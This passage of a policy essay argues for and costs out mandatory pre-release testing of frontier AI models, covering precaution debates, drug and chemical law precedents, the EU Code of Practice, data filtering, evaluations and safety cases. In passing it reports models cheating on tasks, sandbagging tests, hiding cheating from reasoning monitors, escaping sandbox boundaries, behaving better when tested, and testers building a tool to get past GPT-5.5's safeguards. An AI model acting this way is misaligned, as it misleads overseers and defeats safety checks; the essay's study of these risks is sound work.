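| Delay costs $20 billion | 6.7% |
| Harm is $100 billion | 16.7% |
| Harm is $10 trillion | 0.2% |
| Testing averts 10% of the harm | 5% |
| Testing averts 60% of the harm | 0.8% |

On the original numbers, someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% should narrowly support testing, because the expected saving is $6 billion and the cost is $5 billion. They should oppose it if the delay costs more than $6 billion, if the harm is below about $830 billion, or if testing averts less than 25% of the harm. Someone who puts the chance at 10% can support testing with much less confidence in the tests, which then need to avert only 5% of the harm. Tests that avert none of the harm don't justify the delay, however likely a catastrophe is.

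This method is attractive because nobody has to know the exact chance of catastrophe. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), Sunstein recommends such break-even analysis when officials know only a range. For example, they should go ahead with a rule that costs $100 million if its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion.

Sunstein uses a 1% to 5% chance of catastrophe as one illustrative range. For AI testing, the break-even of 1.7% falls inside that range, so the range alone wouldn't show whether testing is worth its cost. Experts could argue for years about whether the true figure is 1.5% or 2%. But if the developer could cut the cost of the delay below $3 billion, the break-even would drop below 1%, and testing would be worth its cost at every point in the range. Faster testing may therefore settle the question sooner than better forecasts would.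 Sunstein accepts that break-even analysis doesn't work when people can't even agree on a range.

The same arithmetic explains why supporters want testing to be required rather than left to developers' judgment. A company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a trillion-dollar catastrophe would cost the developer $50 billion. If the developer bears the whole cost of the delay and considers only its own accounts, its break-even chance is 5 / (0.3 × 50), or about 33%. A test that is well worth its cost to the public can therefore be a net loss for the company. Making the company liable for the damage only partly solves this, because it would go bankrupt long before it had paid. The leading developers do test their models, so their managers clearly consider more than this calculation. But they also compete with each other, and at every release they have an incentive to test less.

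### The burden on the seller in drug and chemical law

Supporters often point to drug regulation. In 1937, more than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous liquid. Its maker hadn't tested the mixture for toxicity, and no law required it to. The next year, Congress made companies submit evidence of safety to the FDA before they could sell a new drug. If the agency didn't object within 60 days, the company could normally go ahead.

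The second big change came in 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. Congress began requiring companies to provide evidence that a new drug was effective, in addition to evidence that it was safe, and to wait for FDA approval before selling it. The 1938 law had already required companies to produce evidence of safety, but it allowed them to sell a drug if the FDA took no action.

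Europe took a different approach to chemicals with its "no data, no market" rule, which took effect in 2007. A company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must register it and supply data about its hazards. Larger quantities require more data. For most substances, a company with a complete file can sell without regulators' approval, though they can restrict the substance later if the data raise concerns.

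Applied to AI, the chemicals rule would require developers to test every frontier model and file the results, with more extensive testing for more capable or more widely used models. The 1938 law would add a waiting period in which a regulator could object. The 1962 law would require a regulator's approval before sale. People who call for "an FDA for AI" usually mean the 1962 approach, but the other two also require the seller to produce evidence.

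Most sellers don't have to prove that a product is safe before releasing it. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official summary of European law, says consumers must in most cases demonstrate the danger of a product already on the market, with medicines, pesticides and food additives as the exceptions. Environmental campaigners have long resented this, and a text on precaution among the environmental justice papers of CalEPA (2003), California's environmental agency, criticizes the treatment of products as "innocent until proven guilty". The precedents show that governments can put the burden of proof on the seller, and usually do so for products they already believe to be hazardous. Part of the disagreement over frontier models is whether they belong in that group.

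The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, rejects the comparison with drugs. Its paper *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) argues that rules of this kind are poorly suited to large language models and that governments should regulate particular applications instead. This objection has some merit. A trial can measure what a given dose of a drug does to patients with a particular disease, but no trial could measure what a general-purpose model does to everyone who might use it.

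The objection is weaker against the chemicals rule. Solvents also have many uses, and regulators begin by asking about properties that matter in most of them, such as toxicity and flammability. A model's ability to help a novice make a pathogen is a similar property. Rules for particular applications would do little about this danger, since someone who wants to make a weapon won't register an application.

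### Acting before the proof arrives

Bengio and colleagues call the general problem the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may lock in measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, the harm may happen before they act.

A testing duty eases this dilemma because it produces evidence and is fairly easy to repeal. It could still go wrong in the way Bengio and colleagues fear. If a law had named the tests of research ability that Anthropic has since dropped, developers would now be running them with no benefit. A sensible law would require testing for certain dangers and leave the choice of tests open to revision. The Commission likewise insists that precautionary measures be subject to review as the science develops.

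Waiting for evidence of harm has a particular drawback when a product changes quickly. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* reports the European Environment Agency's observation that by the time the evidence is clear, the maker has modified the technology and can claim that the new version is safe. Versions 5.1 and 5.2 of Fable and Mythos came only ten weeks apart, hardly enough time for outside scientists to complete a large study.

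Developers have already acted on dangers they couldn't prove. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against misuse for weapons, although it had not established that the model needed them. In July, OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT agent, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards before releasing new models that year because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

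These decisions are good evidence that a company can take precautions without halting its business, but nobody knows whether the safeguards stopped an attack, so they don't establish that the precautions were needed. The decisions also depended on the default each company chose for cases of doubt. Anthropic treated doubt about weapons as a reason for more protection, but its rules on automated AI research let it carry on when in doubt. If a law set the default, a developer couldn't choose a different one for each danger.

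European judges have given public authorities the same freedom. In 1998, the European Court of Justice upheld the European Commission's ban on British beef exports, which was meant to limit the spread of mad cow disease. The court held that when a risk to human health is uncertain, institutions may take protective measures before its seriousness is fully apparent. The ruling allows authorities to act but doesn't oblige them to, so supporters of mandatory testing still need to persuade a legislature to require it.

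### Whether precaution forbids everything

Sunstein objected in 2003 that the precautionary principle, in its strong form, gives no guidance. Regulating a technology creates risks, and so does leaving it alone, so a principle that forbids any step that might cause serious harm forbids both. Holding back a model might delay a medicine or leave a software flaw unrepaired, and somebody could die as a result. Sunstein thinks the principle seems useful only because people overlook some of the risks. For example, they dislike losses more than they value equal gains, and they worry about dangers that come easily to mind.

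This is a serious objection to "no release until the model is shown to be safe", but it does little to weaken the Rio claim, and Sunstein doesn't intend it to. In the same article, he accepts that a government shouldn't need certainty of harm before it regulates, and that even a low risk may be enough.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner answered with a narrower principle in 2006. In his example, which Sunstein retells in the 2024 article, you choose between an option that either gives you $100 or gets you shot and one that gives you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, you should take the second, because an extra $50 isn't worth the chance of being shot. Choosing the option with the least bad worst case is called maximin. Gardiner would use it only when the threat is realistic, there are no reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and people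 care little about what they give up by avoiding it.

A few weeks of testing fits these conditions fairly well, at least for someone who thinks AI catastrophe is a realistic threat with unknown odds, since the public gives up only a few weeks' use of a slightly better model. An indefinite ban doesn't fit, because it would mean giving up things people care about a great deal.

Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), replies that Gardiner has chosen the easy cases. When a cheap precaution is certain to prevent a catastrophe, nearly every decision rule recommends it, so the example gives no guidance when the precaution is expensive. On Steel's account of Gardiner's conditions, the precaution must also be certain to work, but testing is not. In the example above, it averted only 30% of the harm. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe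 in Climate Change*, similarly complain that philosophers rely on such principles in climate policy because they assume that the remedy is cheap and ready to use, when it may be neither.

Steel's own version of the principle deals with this better. It starts from the rule that uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction, then requires the precaution to be proportional to the threat. Proportionality involves two checks. The first is consistency, which means that the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also rule it out. The second is efficiency, which means preferring a less burdensome precaution among those that pass the first check.

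The version that says "ban anything that might cause irreversible harm" fails the consistency check because a ban on new models might itself cause irreversible harm, to patients who die waiting for a treatment. Another version says "where there is some scientific evidence that a model could cause a catastrophe, take reasonable steps to find out". Testing passes the check under this version unless there is similar evidence that testing could cause a catastrophe. That is a reasonable concern after the Hugging Face breach, but it is a reason to test in a more secure environment, since a developer that skips the tests still has the same model on its computers.

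Sunstein has also moved some way towards precaution. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) still called the maximin rule generally a terrible idea for regulation but found it attractive under certain conditions. By 2024, he thought strong protective measures were reasonable against catastrophes of unknown probability when waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he named AI as a possible case. He continued to warn that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains, and that a society that spends everything on one possible catastrophe has nothing left for the next. These are strong objections to a long halt but weak ones to a few weeks of testing.

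### False alarms and the innovation principle

Tests can also flag models that would have done no harm, which the simple break-even formula leaves out. Suppose that testing wrongly holds back 10% of harmless models, and that each mistake costs another $20 billion. That adds about $2 billion to the expected cost of testing and raises the break-even chance from 1.7% to 2.3%. If testing holds back half of all harmless models, the break-even chance rises to 4.8%. Frequent false alarms can therefore make a testing requirement cost more than it saves, even when the test itself causes only a short delay.

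Critics think regulators ignore this loss because nobody sees the product that never appeared. *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, attacks a Hawaii bill that would have required "affirmative proof of safety" from AI developers. It draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued in 1988 that people who aren't allowed to try anything until they know how it will turn out can't try anything, and also lose the chance to reduce the hazards they already live with. The article recommends treating algorithms as innocent until proven guilty, the default that the campaigners in CalEPA's papers complained about.

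Industry has tried to turn this concern into a principle. In 2013, the European Risk Forum, an industry-funded think tank, asked the presidents of the European Union's institutions to adopt an "innovation principle", which would require officials to assess and address the effect on innovation whenever they consider a new rule. The OECD points out that this principle, unlike the precautionary principle, has no legal basis, though European policy documents now refer to it.

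Read literally, the innovation principle requires officials to consider how a rule might harm innovation. That is compatible with a testing rule, and the Commission's version of precaution already requires officials to compare the benefits and drawbacks of acting and of not acting. The principle does conflict with the claim that nothing may proceed until shown safe, because that claim leaves out the drawbacks of waiting.

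The OECD illustrates the difficulty by imagining a modern regulator who must approve the first steam engine. A regulator who knew about global warming might have refused, and the world would have lost the industrial growth that lifted most people out of scarcity. The OECD suggests authorising the engine with small trials and regular reviews instead of making a single yes-or-no decision. This works for harms that build up slowly enough to notice, as the engine's did, but less well for sudden harms, which supporters of testing before release worry about most.

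### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Other critics want stronger evidence before governments adopt drastic policies. In 2024, seventeen researchers led by Rishi Bommasani argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before policymakers adopt a "highly committal" policy. Twenty researchers, again led by Bommasani, developed the argument in *Science* in 2025. By then, Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, had vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models, and called for rules based on empirical evidence.

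Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers study what is easy to measure, so they know more about a model's openly offensive remarks than about its subtler prejudices. And a good record is weak evidence that a rare disaster won't happen. The space shuttle *Challenger* had completed nine flights before it broke apart in 1986. A government that acts only on existing evidence will neglect whatever nobody has studied, and will have no way to make companies study it.

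Casper and colleagues also compare the calls for evidence with the tactics of the tobacco and oil industries. They quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on smoking "unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". They add that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had ties to companies that the article didn't list. Its authors later added a general note that some affiliations were missing. These ties are a good reason to read the article carefully, but they don't make its argument wrong. The tobacco companies were wrong because strong evidence against smoking already existed in 1965. The evidence on AI catastrophe is much thinner, and Casper and colleagues caution against treating everyone who asks for evidence as a single camp.

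The two sides disagree less about testing than they seem to. Bommasani and colleagues set their high standard for policies that commit a government heavily, which a duty to test and report does not do. Their 2025 article in *Science* also calls for policies that produce evidence faster. Casper and colleagues want regulation to begin with such policies, and they propose 15 goals for them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, likewise recommends "evidence-generating policy" because the science of evaluating AI is still immature. Three of the report's leaders, Jennifer Chayes, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Fei-Fei Li, also co-wrote the *Science* article.

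The two sides still disagree about what should follow a worrying or inconclusive result. The standard that Bommasani and colleagues propose would require a government to have strong evidence before it could hold a model back. Casper and colleagues argue that harmful industries have used high standards like this to keep regulation away for decades. Requiring the tests doesn't settle this disagreement, but it does let both sides use test results rather than guesses when they next argue about a particular model.

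### Whether "prove it safe" is a ban

Some critics read the demand for proof of safety literally. Nobody can prove that a frontier model will never cause serious harm, and nobody knows what such a proof would look like, so a law that required one would ban frontier AI, even if its sponsors didn't intend that. If officials didn't enforce the law literally, they might accept a few thousand pages of paperwork that only large companies can afford, or proof of something narrow and irrelevant.

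Supporters can reply that no working law requires proof of zero risk. The FDA approves drugs with serious side effects when the benefits are large enough. The European Commission warns that precautionary measures "must not aim at zero risk", which it says rarely exists. A reasonable rule would require only that the remaining risk be acceptable, and a developer could argue this in a safety case.

The reply is sound, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. According to the European Commission, European law lets authorities approve a substance only for tests if nobody can evaluate its risk to health with sufficient certainty. This rule works for drugs because scientists know how to run a clinical trial. Nobody has an equally reliable trial for a frontier model. If a regulator applied the drug standard to today's evidence, it might have to refuse every new frontier model, including harmless ones.

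A rule can avoid this in two ways. It can state how much remaining risk is acceptable and what evidence would be enough, which is hard while so few developers have put a number on either. Or it can require something milder than blocking the release when results are inconclusive, such as stronger filters, a smaller group of users, or a few more weeks of testing. The developer would still carry the burden of proof, but failing to meet it would limit or delay the release rather than prevent it.

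## What a rigorous programme of training and testing would require

A developer that must show a model's risk is acceptable has to start collecting evidence before the model exists. If it waits until the last month before release, it can no longer change the training data without retraining the model, and it will set its pass marks after seeing the results.

The most detailed written standard for this work is the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The Code gives developers one way to meet their duties under the European Union's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models. Signing is voluntary, and the independent experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would cover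 only about 5 to 15 companies.

### The plan

Before training, the developer writes down what it expects the model to be able to do, which dangers that could create, which tests it will run and what result would make it stop. Written predictions make surprises easier to notice. Suppose the plan predicts that the finished model will score 40% to 50% on a virology test, and a checkpoint scores 60% halfway through the run. A team that might otherwise have simply been pleased with the score now knows that it has misjudged this run and may have misjudged the other dangers too.

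The Code includes most of this. For each serious risk, the developer must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier higher than the model has reached. It must also estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest tier any of its models has reached. The developer must cover at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and large-scale manipulation of people.

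Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would go further by having developers submit a safety case to the government before a frontier training run, as operators of nuclear power plants do before building one. Regulators might eventually have to approve the run. Belfield thinks that sharing a risk assessment would add little burden, because companies already assess risk when they plan a run that takes months. That is plausible for the paperwork, but waiting for approval could be a much greater burden, and the regulator would have to rely on a forecast of the model's risks because the model would not yet be trained.

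All the leading companies have a written framework, and METR (2025) has released a public-domain template based on the Code, so a newcomer doesn't have to start from nothing. The content of the frameworks is patchier, as Ziosi and colleagues found that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. This makes it hard to know whether the tests cover the right dangers.

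### Choosing the training data

A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this by training several models, each with 6.9 billion weights, from scratch on differently filtered data.

Their filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for terms associated with risky biology. A language model had compiled the list of terms from about 24,500 documents on the subject. Around 92% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks and went straight into the training data. A small language model then scored the rest and removed those it rated as dangerous. The team had trained this model on nearly 200,000 examples, some of them labelled by experts.

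The researchers compared a strong filter with a weak one. The strong filter skipped the second stage and deleted everything the word search had caught, which was 8.4% of the main training data. The weak filter did the same until the last 50 billion of the 550 billion training tokens (fragments of words), where it used both stages. In that last part, the weak filter deleted 5% of the documents and the strong filter deleted 9.4%.

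Filtering left the models with much less knowledge of the dangerous biology, and the team saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models still showed substantial resistance when the researchers tried to teach them the missing material with up to 10,000 steps of extra training on 300 million tokens. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of extra training.

Filtering out dangerous text took about 0.83% of the computing power used in training, or a day and a half on 80 advanced chips. The share should be smaller for larger models, because the computing power needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, while that needed for training also rises with the size of the model. The bigger drawback is that filtering also removes useful text.

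Two things make this result less reassuring for a frontier model. The team trained its unfiltered model only until it scored 50% on a four-option test of risky biology, where guessing scores 25%, so there was not much knowledge to remove. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through web search, which most frontier models can use. None of the defences that the team tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

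Later work gives some reason to think that filtering still works as models grow. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites tests on language models of up to 1.8 billion weights, still tiny by frontier standards, in which filtering reduced knowledge of the removed subject more in larger models. The paper also cites a cautionary result involving Evo 2, a genome model trained without certain viral data. When researchers gave it the missing viral genomes, it improved at some potentially dangerous tasks. The paper's own experiment trains protein models of several sizes with different amounts of filtering, and measures how much computing power it takes to restore the lost ability. Developers should report this figure so that readers can compare it with the computing power a real attacker could obtain.

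Other researchers have tried more precise methods than deleting whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens, since unwanted passages often sit inside otherwise harmless documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) keeps the unwanted text but steers what the model learns from it into one part of the weights, which the developer then erases. In a test on Wikipedia, this method removed more biology knowledge than deleting articles did for the same loss of other knowledge, and it was less affected by mislabelled text.

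*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) puts a special marker in front of dangerous sentences and trains the model to recognise what it must refuse, while leaving the knowledge in the model. This preserves more useful science but seems a poor fit for published weights, because anyone who downloads them can try to train the refusals away and get at the knowledge.

Most frontier developers do some basic filtering of training data, but it may have little to do with weapons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing duplicates, personal information and explicit material before training. It defers filters for individual harms until future models.

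### Keeping the later tests honest

Training can also make later tests unreliable, because a model may simply remember the answers if the test questions get into its training data. Test makers therefore often put a unique string of characters, called a canary, into their files so that developers can find and remove them. The Code gives this as an example of good practice. Developers can't use the canary to find paraphrased questions or copies that lack the string. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends private or newly written questions where possible, which means paying experts to write more of them as models improve.

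Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and overseers read it for signs of cheating or deception. If a developer penalises a model during training whenever its written reasoning mentions cheating, the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without writing it down. An overseer who later reads reasoning that doesn't mention cheating can't tell which of these the model learned to do.

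A rigorous programme would keep the model's written reasoning away from whatever grades the model. This takes little effort, but the developer gives up an easy way to make the model look better behaved. The programme would also have to check for accidental exposure, since a grader that receives the model's full output also receives the reasoning, even if nobody intended it.

The Code covers this only briefly. One of its examples of a possible safeguard is removing training data that might make a model's written reasoning unfaithful. It also calls for developers to describe the limits of their safeguards, including cases where training on examples of bad behaviour makes such behaviour harder to spot later. A stricter standard would require developers to state how much of the training exposed the model's reasoning to a grader.

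### Tests, stopping rules and security during training

Before the training run starts, the developer should set the points at which it will test the model. The Code calls these trigger points and lets developers define them by time, computing power, stage of development or who has access. The tests can be light and automated. Computing power is usually a more sensible measure than time, because a run that goes faster than planned may reach a dangerous ability before the next scheduled test.

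According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers have begun building dashboards that show test results during a run, although this wasn't yet established practice in April 2025. The Forum recommends looking into surprisingly low scores as well as high ones, since a low score may come from a broken test or a model that underperforms on purpose.

A stopping rule states what result halts the run, who has to halt it, and what must be true before it resumes. Under the Code, a developer may continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, or soon won't be, it must add protections and assess the risks again before going on. This stopping rule applies to training as well as release, but the developer writes the risk tiers and decides whether the model has crossed them.

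Pausing training is expensive if the chips sit idle. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, 100,000 chips cost $4.8 million a day, or about $34 million a week. A developer can reduce this expense by saving the checkpoint and using the chips for other work, but it still loses time to competitors. That may be why firm promises to pause, like the one Anthropic dropped, are rare.

Developers also have to protect the unfinished model from theft and prevent it from causing harm. Under the Code, they should plan for outside attackers with resources equivalent to about ten experienced professionals, several months and up to €1 million, and for insiders, including AI models. Developers keep a register of every copy of the weights, encrypt the weights, limit who can access them, and run models inside sandboxes, which are closed environments meant to contain the models' actions. A developer is exempt if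 people can already download a more capable model, since a thief would gain little.

Good security costs money and slows research. In September 2024, Belfield wrote that no company had reached the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. A company at that level could probably stop criminal gangs and insiders.

Sandboxes also fail. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found cases of its recent models acting beyond a test's intended boundaries. Some cyber tests deliberately lower a model's safeguards to see what it can do, which leaves the sandbox as the main protection. Testers need to attack the sandbox themselves before they put a model in it.

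### Testing the release candidate

After post-training, the developer freezes a candidate. It stops changing the weights, filters and instructions it plans to release, and gives that version to every tester. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that without a freeze, the model may change so much in a month that outsiders test something different from what the public gets. Anthropic's weapons experts had a version of this problem with Mythos 5.1, because most of them worked with an early checkpoint.

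The developer should also settle its methods and pass marks before anyone sees a result. The Frontier Model Forum calls this preregistration and reports that some developers sometimes do it. Recording the question, scoring and analysis in advance makes it harder to change the pass mark afterwards. The Forum adds that preregistration is sometimes undesirable, because testers often discover a test's faults only while running it. In those cases, the developer could publish the original plan along with each change and the reason for it.

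Capability tests need a version of the model without safeguards and a serious effort to bring out what it can do. Under the Code, this effort must at least match what the relevant attackers could manage. OpenAI reports that when the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget in its cyber tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the end. Because more effort could raise such a score further, the developer can present it only as a minimum.

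Scores can also come out too high. METR first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had cheated on some of the tasks, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

OpenAI also recommends reporting the cost per success when testers can make repeated attempts. A model that succeeds only once in 20 tries may still be dangerous, because at $50 a try, an attacker can expect to pay about $1,000 for a success.

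Testers need to put the same effort into attacking the safeguards. The UK institute's testers used a coding agent to build a tool for attacking GPT-5.5. The tool carried one method of getting past the safeguards through each step of a long conversation, and the method worked across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. Testers who only typed clever questions would probably have reported stronger safeguards than the model had.

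If the developer later retrains the model or gives it new tools, the old results may no longer apply. The Code requires a full new assessment before the changed model goes on sale if the change is deliberate and seriously undermines the original case for release. The requirements are lighter for a model that scores no higher than one the developer has already assessed and that raises no new kind of danger. This reduces the work needed for small updates, but developers must rely on quick tests to tell whether an update is small.

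### Outside testers

The Code requires independent outside testers as well as the developer's own. A developer can go without outside testers if the model is no riskier than one the developer has already assessed, or if the developer looked early for qualified testers and couldn't find any. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when judging the risk. Under the Code, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most risks and methods. miclchen notes that AEF-1, a separate standard for outside testing, also says that substantially new systems often need at least that long.

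Charnock and colleagues explain that in one to three weeks, testers can often find only the obvious weaknesses, using tests they already have. With more time, they can design tests for the particular model, fix those tests when they break and run them again. The developer has to spare staff to support the testers and may have to delay the release. Reported testing periods have generally been shorter than the Code's 20 days.

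The Code asks for adequate access without fixing what that means in each case. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels:

| Access | What testers can do | When it may be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send requests and read the outputs, sometimes including the reasoning | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| Grey-box | Also retrain the model on their own data and see some of its internal numbers | Significant jumps in ability |
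| White-box | Examine and alter the model's internal workings | Very large jumps, or when the release depends on the result |

Testers with deeper access to a model find more problems, but they could also leak more information. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the weights on their own servers or having testers work on site. White-box access should be normal under any rule that makes release depend on outside tests, but outside testers often get only black-box access.

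Testers also need to be free to publish. The Code lets outside testers keep control over publishing their findings. After release, developers must offer suitable researchers free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, and may not retaliate against those who follow the rules. Developers can normally delay publication for at most 30 business days.

Funding is a harder problem. The Code's definition of independence rules out financial dependence on the developer, but someone has to pay for the testing. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* describes philanthropic money as unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund. This would make a tester's verdict less dependent on any one company's money, although testers would still depend on the industry as a whole.

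Standards for testers are recent. OpenAI recommends that a test report state what claim it supports, exactly which system the testers used, how much time and computing power they had, how they drew out the model's ability, and how they checked for cheating and other distortions. The list is sensible, even though it comes from a company that testers will judge in such reports. It doesn't cover how outsiders should test for misalignment.

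Governments have also begun to agree on common methods. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) offers outside testers guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes nine countries and the European Union. But Brundage et al. (2026) observe that AI still gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food.

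### The safety case

A safety case explains why a release is acceptable, which test results alone don't do. It consists of a claim, such as "releasing this model to the public won't significantly help anyone make a biological weapon", an argument for the claim, and evidence for each step of the argument. AI developers have borrowed the method from nuclear energy and other dangerous industries. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar requirement in aviation, where developers of aircraft software must document their work so that auditors can trace it.

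The simplest argument for a model's safety is that it lacks the dangerous capability. The Frontier Model Forum describes three ways to support this argument. The developer can show that the model scores below another model already judged safe. It can show that the model doesn't remove an obstacle experts consider decisive, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill. Or it can run an uplift trial that covers a large part of the attack. Such a trial gives the most direct evidence, but it is so expensive that the Forum doubts it is feasible for every model.

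When a model is too capable for the developer to argue that it couldn't cause harm, the developer can accept that the model could help an attacker and use safeguard tests to show that attackers won't get that help. For harm that a model might do by itself, the developer can argue that the model would not do it, and support this with alignment tests and records of its behaviour in use. That evidence is harder to trust, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

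Anthropic used all three arguments in its case for Mythos 5.1. It argued that the model was unable to help create new weapons, that safeguards would prevent it from helping with known ones, and that it behaved well enough not to do harm by itself.

A hypothetical case shows how the parts fit together. A developer wants to release a model through its own servers. It has promised that the release will lead to no more than 15 extra people a year completing one difficult step of the several needed to make a biological weapon. The upper end of the developer's estimate must stay within that limit, which provides a safety margin.

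In an uplift trial with a harmless stand-in for the step, 30 of 100 novices succeed with the unprotected model and 10 of 100 succeed without it. The developer therefore can't argue that the model is unable to help. If 1,000 people with bad intentions tried the step each year, unlimited access to the model would add about 200 successes. (To keep the example short, it treats the 20-point difference as exact.)

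The developer then tests its safeguards by hiring 50 people to attack them for a week each, and one gets through. If 2% of real attackers also get through, the model adds 4 successes a year instead of 200. Somebody might also share a method that works for everyone. In a drill, the developer's staff detect such a leak and close it within a week. One leak a year would then add another 4 successes, which is a week's share of the 200.

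With only one success among 50 attackers, however, the true rate is uncertain. A standard 95% confidence interval runs up to almost 11%, which gives these totals:

| Source of extra successes in a year | Best estimate | Upper estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers who get past the safeguards themselves | 4 | 21 |
| Others who use a leaked method for a week | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 8 | 25 |

The upper estimate is above 15, so the case fails. The developer could improve the safeguards, or test them on more people to narrow the range. If 120 attackers tried and only one got through, the upper estimate would be about 13.

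Even then, the case would have a weakness that more testers can't fix. The drill shows how quickly staff notice a leak that someone announces, but a group of attackers might keep a working method secret. If all 1,000 people used it for two months, they would add about 33 successes. The UK institute's attack on GPT-5.5 shows that methods with a wide reach are a realistic worry. The figure of 1,000 attackers is also a guess, and every total would triple if the real number were 3,000.

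An honest safety case would state both assumptions explicitly. The Code's closest equivalent is the Model Report, in which a developer must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For the imaginary developer, one such condition would be a leak that stayed open for two weeks instead of one. Even with the larger safeguard test, this would raise the upper total from about 13 to about 17, which is over the limit. The report must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can check the developer's reading of the results.

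The developer must finish this report before release and give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, by the time the model goes on sale. It can sometimes submit the report up to 15 business days later if it hands over a shorter version with the main justification straight away. The Code doesn't require the developer to wait for a reply, so the public may get the model before anyone outside the company has read the justification.

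A safety case can also make people complacent. Kierans and colleagues recall that before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, serious safety problems persisted in Japan's nuclear industry despite formal compliance. Because the person who writes a safety case usually wants the release to happen, the developer should pay someone else to look for flaws in its argument, and should publish that person's objections with the case.

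### A calendar for one imaginary developer

The calendar below follows the same developer from its plan to its release. The lengths are illustrative, apart from the 20 business days.

| Weeks | Work | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Write the plan, with predicted scores, pass marks and a stopping rule. Book outside testers. | Approve the training run |
| 5–6 | Filter the data. Remove test questions and check for tampering. | Approve the data |
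| 7–18 | Pretrain the model. Test it after each quarter of the planned computing power. | Continue or stop, four times |
| 19–24 | Carry out post-training and build the filters. Give outsiders an early checkpoint so that they can prepare. | Decide which staff may use the model |
| 25 | Freeze the candidate and lodge the final test plan. | Approve the start of testing |
| 26–29 | Run the developer's tests and the outsiders' tests side by side for 20 business days. | None until the results are in |
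| 30 | Review the results. The safeguard test fails, with an upper estimate of 25 against a limit of 15. | Refuse release |
| 31–32 | Repair the weakness that the successful attacker found. Freeze a second candidate. | Approve a new test |
| 33–34 | Have 120 new people attack the safeguards. One gets through, and the upper estimate falls to 13. | Accept the result |
| 35 | Finish the safety case and have a reviewer attack it. Send the report to the AI Office. | Approve a limited release |
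| 36 | Release the model to vetted customers. | Set the conditions for wider access |

If the safeguards had passed the first time, the developer could have finished its safety case in week 30 and released the model in week 31. The failed test therefore delayed the release by five weeks. Outside testing added much less than four weeks to the schedule, because the developer was running its own tests at the same time. The developer had booked the testers in week 1 and given them an early checkpoint, so they could spend those four weeks testing instead of setting up.

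In weeks 33 and 34, the developer repeats its tests of how the whole system handles other attacks, because a new filter can create a different vulnerability, as Fable 5.1's cyber safeguard did. It doesn't repeat the uplift trial, which still applies because the weights haven't changed. The outside testers get only two weeks with the repaired version, which is defensible because they have already had four weeks with the same weights. If the developer had retrained the model, they would need the full 20 days again.

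In week 30, the managers could have reported the best estimate of 8, which was well below the limit, and released the model on time. But their written plan from week 1 said the decision would be based on the upper estimate, so doing this would have broken their own rule.

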